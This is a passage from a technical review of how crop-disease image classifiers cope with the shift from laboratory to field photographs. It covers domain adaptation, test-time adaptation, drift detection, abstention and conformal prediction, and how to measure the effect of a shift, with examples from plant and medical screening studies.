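Here ε_S and ε_T are its error rates in the source and target domains. D, the distance between the domains, is the largest gap, over all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* can achieve.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. If h is wrong about a field image, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate in the field. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source domain by at most D. If they disagree about a source image, at least one of them is wrong, so the source disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

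Developers can measure source error with the labels they have, and can estimate D from unlabelled images because measuring disagreement requires no labels. They cannot measure λ without field labels, and it can grow while they reduce the other two terms. For example, a network could give healthy field leaves the same features as diseased laboratory leaves, and diseased field leaves the same features as healthy laboratory leaves. With equal class proportions, source error and D could both be zero, yet every field diagnosis would be wrong. The bound would still hold because λ would be 1.

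### Alignment and self-training

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one way to measure how far apart two sets of features are. It needs a kernel k, a function that is large when two images have similar features:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

where s and s′ are source images and t and t′ are target images. The result is small when images resemble those from the other domain as much as those from their own. At each training step, the developer passes a batch of labelled laboratory images and a batch of unlabelled field images through the network, then adds MMD² to the classification loss, much as CORAL adds its own penalty. MMD takes no account of class, so the network can lower it by placing field leaves with late blight next to laboratory leaves with early blight.

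Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the fixed formula with a second classifier, the discriminator, which tries to tell from the features which domain an image came from. The objective is

min over features and classifier, max over discriminator: L_class − λ_d L_domain

The discriminator adjusts its weights to reduce its error, L_domain. The feature layers receive the same gradient with its sign reversed, so they change to make the domains harder to tell apart. Like MMD, this method can match the wrong classes. If disease rates differ between the domains, matching the features exactly also makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose half of the laboratory leaves are diseased but only a tenth of the field leaves are. A network with identical features in both domains and no laboratory errors must classify half of the field leaves as diseased, so at least 40% of its field diagnoses are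 wrong.

Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels:

1. Train on the labelled laboratory images.
2. Predict a label for each field image, and keep the predictions above a confidence threshold.
3. Train on these pseudo-labels together with the real labels, then repeat from step 2.

The model learns what familiar diseases look like in the field if most of the pseudo-labels are right, but it learns its own mistakes if most are wrong. Nogami and colleagues raise this concern about large shifts, and Xiang and colleagues' results support it. About 59% of their network's answers were wrong even on the half of the field images where its confidence was highest.

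### MSUN

The best-known crop result combines these ideas. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *From Laboratory to Field: Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Plant Disease Recognition in the Wild*, built a network called MSUN and adapted it from PlantVillage to four field collections. It passes the features of a ResNet-50 through four parallel groups of filters, some suited to small details and others to the whole leaf. It then minimizes

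L_class + λ_m Σᵢ LMMDᵢ + γ H

LMMD is a local version of MMD that compares the domains one class at a time. It uses true labels for the laboratory images and the network's current class probabilities for the field images. The last term, H, penalizes uncertain predictions on field images. The table compares MSUN's accuracy with that of other methods, including DAN, an earlier network that uses ordinary MMD.

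| Field collection | Classes | No adaptation | DAN | DANN | MSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantDoc, 13 crops | 27 | 30.8% | 33.8% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Apple | 3 | 39.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| Maize | 4 | 76.0% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 96.8% |
| Tomato | 5 | 21.5% | 42.8% | 28.7% | 50.6% |

These gains are large, required no field labels in the training loss, and are the strongest evidence for this approach on crops. But some of the reported figures are inconsistent. MSUN's accuracies on the four maize classes average 89.7%, or 88.6% if weighted by the class sizes in the paper, not the reported 96.8%. The corresponding average without adaptation is 81.6%, so the gain on maize may be about 8 points instead of the reported 21. The class results for tomato also average only 45%.

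Adaptation improved accuracy much more for some diseases than for others, which the averages don't show. On tomato, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 80.8% for Septoria leaf spot, but only from 1.3% to 3.3% for late blight.

The test was also easier than a real deployment in two ways. Wu and colleagues selected the images so that both domains had the same classes, which nobody can guarantee for an unlabelled field. They also studied how accuracy on PlantDoc varied with λ_m and γ, which requires field labels that the method is supposed to work without. Some of the gain may not come from the unlabelled images, since adding the parallel filters without local MMD or the entropy term raised accuracy on PlantDoc to 41.3%.

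### Later results on crops

*A multi-source domain feature adaptation network for potato disease recognition* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several labelled collections, first aligning each one separately with the field images. Other recent studies tested simpler methods and found smaller gains.

Xiang and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 from PlantVillage to 21 PlantDoc classes using 199 unlabelled field images, and tested it on other field images. They repeated this with ten different splits.

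| Method | Accuracy on field images |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.1% |
| Normalization statistics from field images | 34.3% |
| Matching the mean and variance of each feature | 36.6% |
| DANN-style training | 25.2% |

DANN made the model worse, although this was a reduced version that kept the ResNet's features fixed and trained only a small network on top, with only 199 images for 21 classes. Changing the pretrained model helped more than any of these methods. A frozen DINOv2 with a linear classifier scored 43.2% without using field images to adapt its features.

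Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gained more accuracy from normalization statistics in *Lightweight Cross-Domain Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition Through Target-Domain Statistical Calibration*. They gave their network a few labelled field examples of each of five diseases to choose among, and used unlabelled field images to update its statistics during training. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 42.7% with one labelled example per disease and from 44.8% to 54.2% with five. Adding DANN lowered both scores slightly.

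In Paul's rice experiments, by contrast, replacing the statistics hurt the two larger networks, especially where class proportions differed. Zhao and colleagues avoided that mismatch in their test by using equal numbers of images from each class, but images from a farm will rarely be so balanced.

### What unlabelled images added in WILDS

Sagawa and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, using an extension of WILDS with 14.5 million unlabelled examples. As in the original WILDS tests, they chose each method's settings without using test labels. The methods included Noisy Student, a form of self-training that fully trains one model and then uses its predictions to train the next, and SwAV, which pretrains a network on the unlabelled images by grouping similar ones. The table gives scores on the test domains for four of the image tasks.

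| Task | Ordinary training | DANN | Pseudo-labels updated every batch | Noisy Student | SwAV | Ordinary training with the missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | 32.2 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Tumours | 82.0 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| Land use from satellite images | 34.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Wheat heads | 50.5 | – | 42.7 | 49.3 | – | – |

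Unlabelled images clearly helped with tumours and land use but not with finding wheat heads, even though the unlabelled wheat images came from the test regions. Noisy Student's wheat score is too close to that of ordinary training to show harm, but updating pseudo-labels every batch lowered the score by almost 8 points.

The wheat test may understate what self-training can do. The successful methods relied heavily on image augmentation, but Sagawa and colleagues left it out of this test because cropping a photograph can remove some of the labelled boxes. In the animal species test, the unlabelled images came from extra cameras rather than the test cameras, which may explain why those images did not help.

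The last column shows how much the missing labels would have helped. For land use, labelling the extra images raised the score by 23.9 points, while the best method without those labels gained 3.0, about an eighth as much. Sagawa and colleagues also checked their code on a standard benchmark with a shift from photographs to sketches. Every method except CORAL beat ordinary training there, so success on such benchmarks is a poor guide to performance on real shifts.

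### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation needs neither the training images nor a collection made in advance. Its simplest form changes a network's batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature x:

x′ = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

During training, the network learns γ and β and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The developer then replaces μ and σ with values from the incoming images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 on laboratory images, and a lesion produces a value of 120, one standard deviation above the mean. If dim light halves every value, the lesion produces 60, two standard deviations below the laboratory mean. The dim images have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so with the new statistics the lesion is again one standard deviation above the mean.

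Tent, a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of a network's weights. It minimizes the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33. For each batch, Tent computes new values of μ and σ, makes its predictions, and changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers H. The change affects the next batch.

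Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, recomputing the normalization statistics alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. But when they adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the model's initial predictions were wrong, and Tent made it more confident in them. Another method, which also trained on the labelled source images, reached an error rate of 38.7% on the same task.

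### How a stream of images can break adaptation

A sprayer may pass along a scabbed row for several minutes and photograph almost nothing but scab. If a feature is near 10 on every scabbed leaf and near 0 on healthy ones, its mean in an evenly mixed batch is about 5, and the scabbed leaves stand out. In a batch of only scabbed leaves, the mean is about 10, so normalization subtracts the signal that identified the disease. A phone that sends one photograph at a time provides even less data for estimating the mean. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that on satellite images, methods relying on normalization statistics fell to nearly random guessing at the smallest batch sizes.

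In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured these failures on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. Their table of average accuracies includes their own method, SAR.

| Network and method | Images in class order | One image at a time | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with batch normalization, no adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
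| The same network with Tent | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Vision transformer, no adaptation | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| The same transformer with Tent | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |
| The same transformer with SAR | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The vision transformer uses layer normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, so the other images in the batch do not affect them. This removes one cause of failure, but a model can still reach almost zero entropy by giving every image the same label with complete confidence. Niu and colleagues observed networks collapsing in this way. Tent's objective does not reveal the collapse, because the loss keeps falling.

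SAR skips images with high entropy, favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and restores the original weights if entropy falls too low. It took 115 seconds to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with 110 for Tent. MEMO, an older method, adapts to several altered copies of each image and then resets the model. The order of the images therefore doesn't affect it, but it took 55,980 seconds. That is more than a second per image, in which time a sprayer moving at 2 metres per second would travel over 2 metres.

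### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods cope better with difficult streams. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) reports an improvement of about 5% over the previous best method when each batch mixes several kinds of corruption. The corruptions were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle a new cultivar or an unfamiliar stage of disease. *Tempora* (2026) examines how the usefulness of such methods depends on the time available to run them. On crops, Zhao and colleagues tried a test-time method that adjusts an image's frequency content, and it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction.

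All of these methods are hard to tune without field labels, because a developer cannot check which settings work. The number and size of updates can determine whether adaptation helps, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that very simple methods can match sophisticated ones when well tuned. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical images, reports that substitutes for accuracy, such as entropy, fluctuate substantially under shift.

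Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways of choosing settings without the full set of test labels. Only one method was robust to the choice. It reset the model at every step, so it could not accumulate errors or learn from earlier images. The only selection strategies that worked consistently well used some supervision, from either the original training data or a few labelled test images.

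## The case for monitoring and abstaining

Whatever the training method, a model in use will sometimes receive a photograph unlike any it was trained on, such as one showing a new leaf disease or one taken through a muddy lens. Supporters of monitoring want the system to detect such cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every image, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed for a season.

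Monitoring can check whether the stream of images has changed, whether a particular image is unfamiliar, and how accurate the model is now. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. If growers buy phones with a new camera, every image changes a little, but accuracy may stay the same. One photograph of wheat sent to a tomato app is unfamiliar but barely affects the stream. If an advisory service starts calling leaves diseased at an earlier stage, accuracy changes even though the photographs do not.

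### Detecting a change in the stream

A two-sample test compares a set of old images with a set of new ones. It calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. The system raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

When each image is reduced to a single number, such as its average brightness, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_p(z) be the share of old images with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

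Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If 40% of the old images and 65% of the new ones are darker than some level, Z is at least 0.25.

A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and tests on that many numbers at once are weak, so developers summarize each image first. A classifier with 38 classes already does this by turning each photograph into 38 probabilities, which the developer can test separately. To limit false alarms from running 38 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/38 in at least one of them. With 500 images in each set, a gap of about 0.12 in any one probability would be enough.

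Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that some adaptation methods minimize, compares all the numbers at once. To get a p-value, the developer shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

A developer can also train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, using half of the images for training and half for testing. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time, and the chance of it getting at least 120 out of 200 right is only about 0.3%. To help explain an alarm, the developer can look at the images that the classifier most confidently labels as new and see, for example, that the leaves are wet.

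Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. The table gives the share of these shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
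|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the model's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Separate tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Test on the predicted labels only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |

Tests on the model's probabilities did best overall, and a deployed model already computes those probabilities. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly with 100 images or fewer, when it had at most 50 new images to learn from.

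Shifts that affect few images are much harder to detect. When only 10% of the images had changed, the tests on probabilities detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. Removing images of one class, a form of label shift, triggered an alarm in 7% of cases with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. A new disease on 2% of leaves could therefore go undetected for a long time.

These tests also treat images as independent, but consecutive frames from a camera on a farm sprayer show the same row in the same light, so one cloudy morning can look like a significant change. Rabanser and colleagues leave such streams as an open problem. Repeated testing adds false alarms. One test a day at the 5% level would produce about five in a 100-day season even if nothing changed.

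### Scores for unfamiliar images

To decide whether a model should abstain on a photograph, developers score how familiar the image is and set a threshold, often so that 95% of familiar images pass. Four scores are common. In their formulas, z_c is the model's raw score for class c, before conversion to probabilities, and v is the image's feature vector.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the model's confidence in its top answer:

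max_c [ exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(z_j) ]

**Energy** uses the overall size of the raw scores:

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Lower energy means a more familiar image. Energy depends on the size of the raw scores, while confidence depends only on the gaps between them. A model with three classes might give a clear photo of a leaf the scores 10, 5 and 5, and a photo of a boot the scores 3, −2 and −2. Its confidence is 98.7% in both cases, but the energy is about −10 for the leaf and −3 for the boot.

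**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the features are from the centre μ_c of the nearest class:

min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

C is the within-class covariance matrix of the training features. Dividing by it gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from v to the k-th closest training image, usually after scaling all the vectors to length 1:

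‖v − v₍ₖ₎‖

This score does not assume that each class forms a single compact cluster, but the system has to store training features and search them.

All of these scores work better on images far from the training classes than on near ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares them in a benchmark that gives a network trained on ImageNet photographs of other classes. The table shows the AUC in percent, which here is the chance that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50.

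| Score | Near classes | Far classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76 | 85 |
| Energy | 76 | 89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55 | 74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71 | 90 |

For a crop app, a photo of a boot is far from the training classes, and a new leaf disease on a familiar crop is near them. The app therefore has the most trouble with the unfamiliar images that matter most to a grower. Nearest-neighbour distance beat plain confidence on far classes but did worse on near ones, so a better score on far classes doesn't guarantee a better score on near ones.

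Low prevalence makes this worse, as it does for disease alarms. If ten of 1,000 photographs show an unknown disease, the system might flag half of those ten and 5% of the familiar images. An expert would then receive about 55 photographs, five of which show the unknown disease.

A good model may also be right even when an image is unfamiliar. It may correctly diagnose a leaf against a background that was absent from its training images, so a system that flags every new background would send the expert many correct diagnoses to check.

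### Estimating accuracy without labels

Average thresholded confidence uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new images. The developer uses labelled images from the source domain to find the threshold t at which the share of images with confidence below t equals the model's error rate on those images. The model's estimated accuracy in the field is the share of field images with confidence above t.

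For example, a model might label 920 of 1,000 laboratory images correctly and 80 incorrectly. If 80 of the images have confidence below 0.70, the threshold is set at 0.70 to match the number of errors. In the field, 350 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 65%. The 80 low-confidence laboratory images need not be the 80 that the model got wrong. The estimate is correct as long as the share of field images below the threshold equals the share the model gets wrong, but these shares will differ if a shortcut makes the model confident in wrong answers. If the model is wrong about 200 of the 650 field images above the threshold and right about 50 of the 350 below it, its true accuracy is 50%.

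Comparing two models' predictions gives another estimate of error. When the models disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of images on which they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of field photographs, their average error rate is at least 15%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on error, because both models can make the same mistake.

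Developers estimate field accuracy from how often models agree, because field agreement plotted against laboratory agreement often follows the same line as the plot for accuracy. Suppose pairs of models agree on 95% of laboratory images and 76% of field images. The odds of agreement have fallen from 19:1 to about 3.2:1, a factor of six. If the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor, a model with 96% laboratory accuracy goes from odds of 24:1 to 4:1, which is 80% accuracy in the field. In practice, developers fit the line to many pairs of models. But models trained on the same curated images may share a shortcut, and then they can agree on wrong answers.

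No method of this kind can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different labels. Two farms could send identical sets of 1,000 photographs, with brown spots in 300 of them. The spots are disease on one farm and spray damage on the other. A model that labels the spotted leaves diseased and the rest healthy is 100% accurate on the first farm and 70% accurate on the second. Any estimate based on the photographs and the model must be the same for both farms, so it is wrong by at least 15 points on at least one of them. Rabanser and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a shift can reduce accuracy by any amount.

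### Abstaining

A system that can abstain gives an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage. The figures below are for an imaginary model tested on 1,000 field photographs.

| Confidence required | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
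|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 140 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 40% | 10% |

If a wrong diagnosis costs a grower €50 and an expert's opinion costs €5, asking the expert is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. This calculation requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy, which it often doesn't after a shift. The error rate can also barely fall as the model abstains on more images. Xiang and colleagues' network would have gained very little by abstaining on half of the field images, because it was wrong almost as often on the half where it was most confident.

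A single point on the curve is not enough to compare models. In the FarmerChat test, GPT-5.4's diagnoses were right more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but GPT-5.4 declined to answer far more often. Gemini might have done better if it had answered only its most confident cases, so the test does not show which model is better at detecting its own errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. For a 90% guarantee, the developer proceeds as follows:

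1. Collect n labelled images that the model did not train on, and give each the score 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the limit.
3. For a new image, return every class whose own value of 1 − p is within the limit.

With 99 calibration images, the limit is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. A leaf with probabilities of 0.6 for late blight, 0.3 for early blight and 0.1 for healthy would get the set "late blight or early blight". An app could give a diagnosis when the set has one class and ask an expert otherwise.

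The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, which will return larger sets.

After a shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. The chance that the set contains the right label can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Laboratory and field photographs of leaves barely overlap, so the guaranteed chance is close to zero. The sets may not grow, so the user may get no warning. For example, if a model gives a wrong disease a probability of 0.99, the set contains only that disease.

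Label shift can break the guarantee too, because the 90% is an average over classes. The sets might include the right answer for 94% of healthy leaves and 54% of diseased ones. If a tenth of the leaves are diseased, the average is 90%, but in an outbreak that affects half of them, it is 74%. Developers can prevent this by choosing a separate limit for each class, as long as the distribution of images within each class stays the same. For covariate shift, they can apply importance weights to the calibration images, though this has the same weaknesses as importance weighting in training.

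### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

Image-quality gates are a simple form of abstention in which the system rejects photographs that are too dark or blurred. The best-known field study of one is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that were using a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a result could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle deliver one in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy.

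Google trained a medical AI model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected scan showed no disease. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that concerns about the time, cost and travel of referrals led some nurses to discourage patients from taking part. The internet connection caused further delays. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according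 to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

The team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that patients travelled only if a specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The threshold remained a compromise, since a looser one would have let through more images in which the disease might not be visible.

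*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a Thai trial that screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in this trial at 8% to 39%. A system that is highly accurate on the images it accepts can therefore still create a large burden by rejecting others.

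Rejected images are not a random sample. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of the patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. The human readers in that study each classed between 3% and 27% of the images as ungradable, so people also disagree about where to set the threshold. In crops, a wilted or curled leaf may be harder to photograph sharply than a healthy one, so a system that discards poor images without flagging them could miss the sickest plants.

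In a phone app, an unusable image is often easy to replace, because the farmer is still next to the plant and can take another picture if the app explains what was wrong with the first. A sprayer has already moved past the plant, so its developers have to decide in advance whether it sprays when the image is unusable.

### Shifts that do no harm

Many real shifts barely affect accuracy, and Koh and colleagues left several out of the WILDS benchmark for this reason. One model identified which of nine kinds of road user, vehicle and sign appeared in photographs taken from cars. It scored 87.1% on a mixture of day and night images and 89.7% on images from outside daytime hours. Another model for the same task, trained on images from New York, scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. A model trained to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written up to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less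 accurate on later reviews than a model trained on reviews from those later years.

Whether a shift does harm depends on the task. Koh and colleagues note that earlier studies found lower accuracy at night when models had to draw boxes around objects or outline them, and suggest that it is easier to recognize a car from its tail lights than to locate its edges. Similarly, a camera might still count plants at dusk but miss small lesions.

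Rabanser and colleagues also detected harmless shifts. Their tests found a difference between photographs of objects taken from one side and from the other, although the model was just as accurate on both. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test images of the handwritten digits, partly because the sixes were drawn slightly differently. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labelling the images that a separate classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on those. This takes few labels, but the selected images are unusual by design, so low accuracy on them may overstate the problem in the whole stream.

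In crop inspection, the disease itself may also cause an alarm. If rust spreads through a field, the model's outputs change because it is correctly detecting more rust. Researchers testing breast-screening software at 12 London sites monitored how many women the system would recall and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. A crop team that adjusted its threshold to keep the number of alarms constant could hide an outbreak.

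Retraining may not help even when a fall in accuracy is confirmed. Koh and colleagues used police records to predict which stops in New York would turn up a weapon. Precision was lowest in the Bronx, but a model trained only on stops there did no better than one trained on the same number of stops from the whole city. They suggest that the records may not contain enough information. A blurred photograph of a leaf can also lack the information needed for a correct prediction.

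False alarms take up the time of the people who must catch the real errors. Retinal Physician describes an English evaluation of eight eye-screening systems, which flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of cases with no visible retinopathy. Depending on the system, screening would have removed between 26% and 77% of cases from the human graders' queue.

### A monitoring routine for a crop camera

Suppose a tractor-mounted camera photographs 10,000 leaves a week across 20 fields. A team could monitor it as follows:

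1. **Check every image for blur and exposure.** Record each rejection with its field, hour and cause. If rejections rise suddenly, clean the lens and check the lamps before changing the model.
2. **Send doubtful images to an expert.** Use both low confidence and an unfamiliarity score, and set the thresholds so that the expert can get through the queue.
3. **Compare the model's probabilities with those from an earlier period each week.** Use images taken some distance apart, so that they are less alike. After an alarm, look at the most unusual images before deciding whether to retrain.
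4. **Label a random sample each week.** Include images that the model was confident about and images that the quality check rejected, because the other steps can miss errors among the former and hide disease among the latter.

The random sample is the only step that measures accuracy without assuming anything about the shift, provided the labels are right. If the model is correct on a share p of n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

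p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 85% ± 5 points, or 80% to 90%, for 170 correct answers out of 200. With 50 images, the margin would be about 10 points. Images from the same field tend to resemble each other, which widens the interval. If the 200 images come from 20 fields, ten from each, and the correlation between results within a field is 0.2, they give only as much information as about 71 independent images, and the interval is 77% to 93%.

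Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the camera detects a rare disease, because a random sample contains few diseased leaves. If 2% of leaves are infected, a sample of 200 contains about four. The team can instead sample alarms and non-alarms separately. Suppose the camera raises 700 alarms in a week, and the team checks 100 of them and finds that 30 are correct. This suggests about 210 correct alarms among the 700. The team then checks 100 of the 9,300 leaves without an alarm and finds no disease. When a sample of n leaves contains no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% here. The camera could therefore have missed up to about 279 diseased leaves, and its sensitivity could be as low as 43%.

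In an earlier English evaluation of 20,258 eye-screening episodes, also described in Retinal Physician, people reviewed a larger sample, a random 10% of negative cases. On the farm, that would mean checking 930 leaves a week. If none of them were diseased, the camera could have missed at most about 30 diseased leaves that week, and its sensitivity would be at least about 87%. At 30 seconds per leaf, the check would take a pathologist almost eight hours a week.

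## How much of the measured fall is caused by the shift

When a crop model scores 99% on its own collection and 31% on outside photographs, distribution shift may not explain the whole difference. The outside photographs may be harder for any model. Some may have wrong labels or show diseases that were missing from the training set. The 99% may also be too high if the test set contained near-copies of training images.

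The right remedy depends on how much each cause contributes to the fall. Training on field photographs can recover accuracy lost to the shift, but it cannot reveal a lesion hidden behind another leaf or correct a wrong label in the test set.

### Keeping the test images fixed

Most studies train one model and test it on two sets of images. Koh and colleagues argue that this fails to isolate the effect of the shift, and that researchers should keep the test images the same and change the training images. In their wheat example, some regions grow the crop more densely, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. A detector trained in Europe might therefore score lower in North America even if the shift did no harm.

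To measure the fall, researchers compare a source-trained model's score on target images with a reference score. Koh and colleagues describe several ways to obtain the reference, including these:

| Design | Reference model trained on | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target images | Target images | Needs a large labelled training set from the target |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target images | Target images | The model has to fit both domains, which may lower its score |
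| Train-to-train | Source images | Source images | The test images change too |

Koh and colleagues never had enough target images for a test-to-test comparison. They consider a train-to-train comparison reasonable when the two sets of images should be equally hard, as when hundreds of wildlife cameras are divided at random. The 2016 PlantVillage result and Shibuya's comparison between fields are also train-to-train, but without a similar reason to expect equal difficulty. Neither can therefore show how much of the fall is caused by the shift and how much by differences in how hard the images are.

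For the mixed-to-test comparison on wheat, Koh and colleagues replaced European training images with a random half of the images from each Australian and North American session. The resulting detector scored 63.3% on the other half, while a detector trained only on European images scored 49.6%. By this measure, the shift lowered the score by 13.7 points.

The train-to-train comparison gives a much larger number. The European detector scored 77.1% on new images from the European sessions and 51.2% on the full target test set, a gap of 25.9 points. Attributing this whole gap to the shift would nearly double the shift's apparent effect. On satellite images of land use, the train-to-train gap in average accuracy was 6.7 points and the mixed-to-test gap was 4.4.

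The balance between shift and difficulty also varies from place to place:

| Wheat session | European training only | Target images added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (first session) | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

In Kansas, adding target images to the training set raised accuracy almost to the European level, so the shift explains most of the fall there. In Maricopa, accuracy stayed low even with target images added. Koh and colleagues attribute this to wheat heads hidden under leaves and strong contrast in the photographs.

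The 13.7-point estimate could be too low, because more target images in training might have raised the 63.3%. It could also be too high, because the mixed detector trained on images from the same sessions as its test images, an advantage it would not have in a new field.

Comparing a model's score on its own collection with its score on the target images can also hide a shift if the target images are easier. In Paul's rice experiments, models trained on BRRI's field photographs did almost as well on RiceLeafBD's studio photographs as on their own collection, but models trained on RiceLeafBD scored about 0.3 higher on the same studio photographs. The comparison is rough because the scores do not all cover the same classes.

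*PlantDoc* (Singh, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to a mixed-to-test comparison for crop diseases, using photographs from the web. The best network scored 39.87% on cropped leaves after training on PlantVillage, and 70.53% after further training on PlantDoc leaves. On whole photographs, another network's score rose from 15.08% to 29.73%. The test images were not quite the same, because the PlantVillage models were tested on all of PlantDoc and the others on only a fifth of it.

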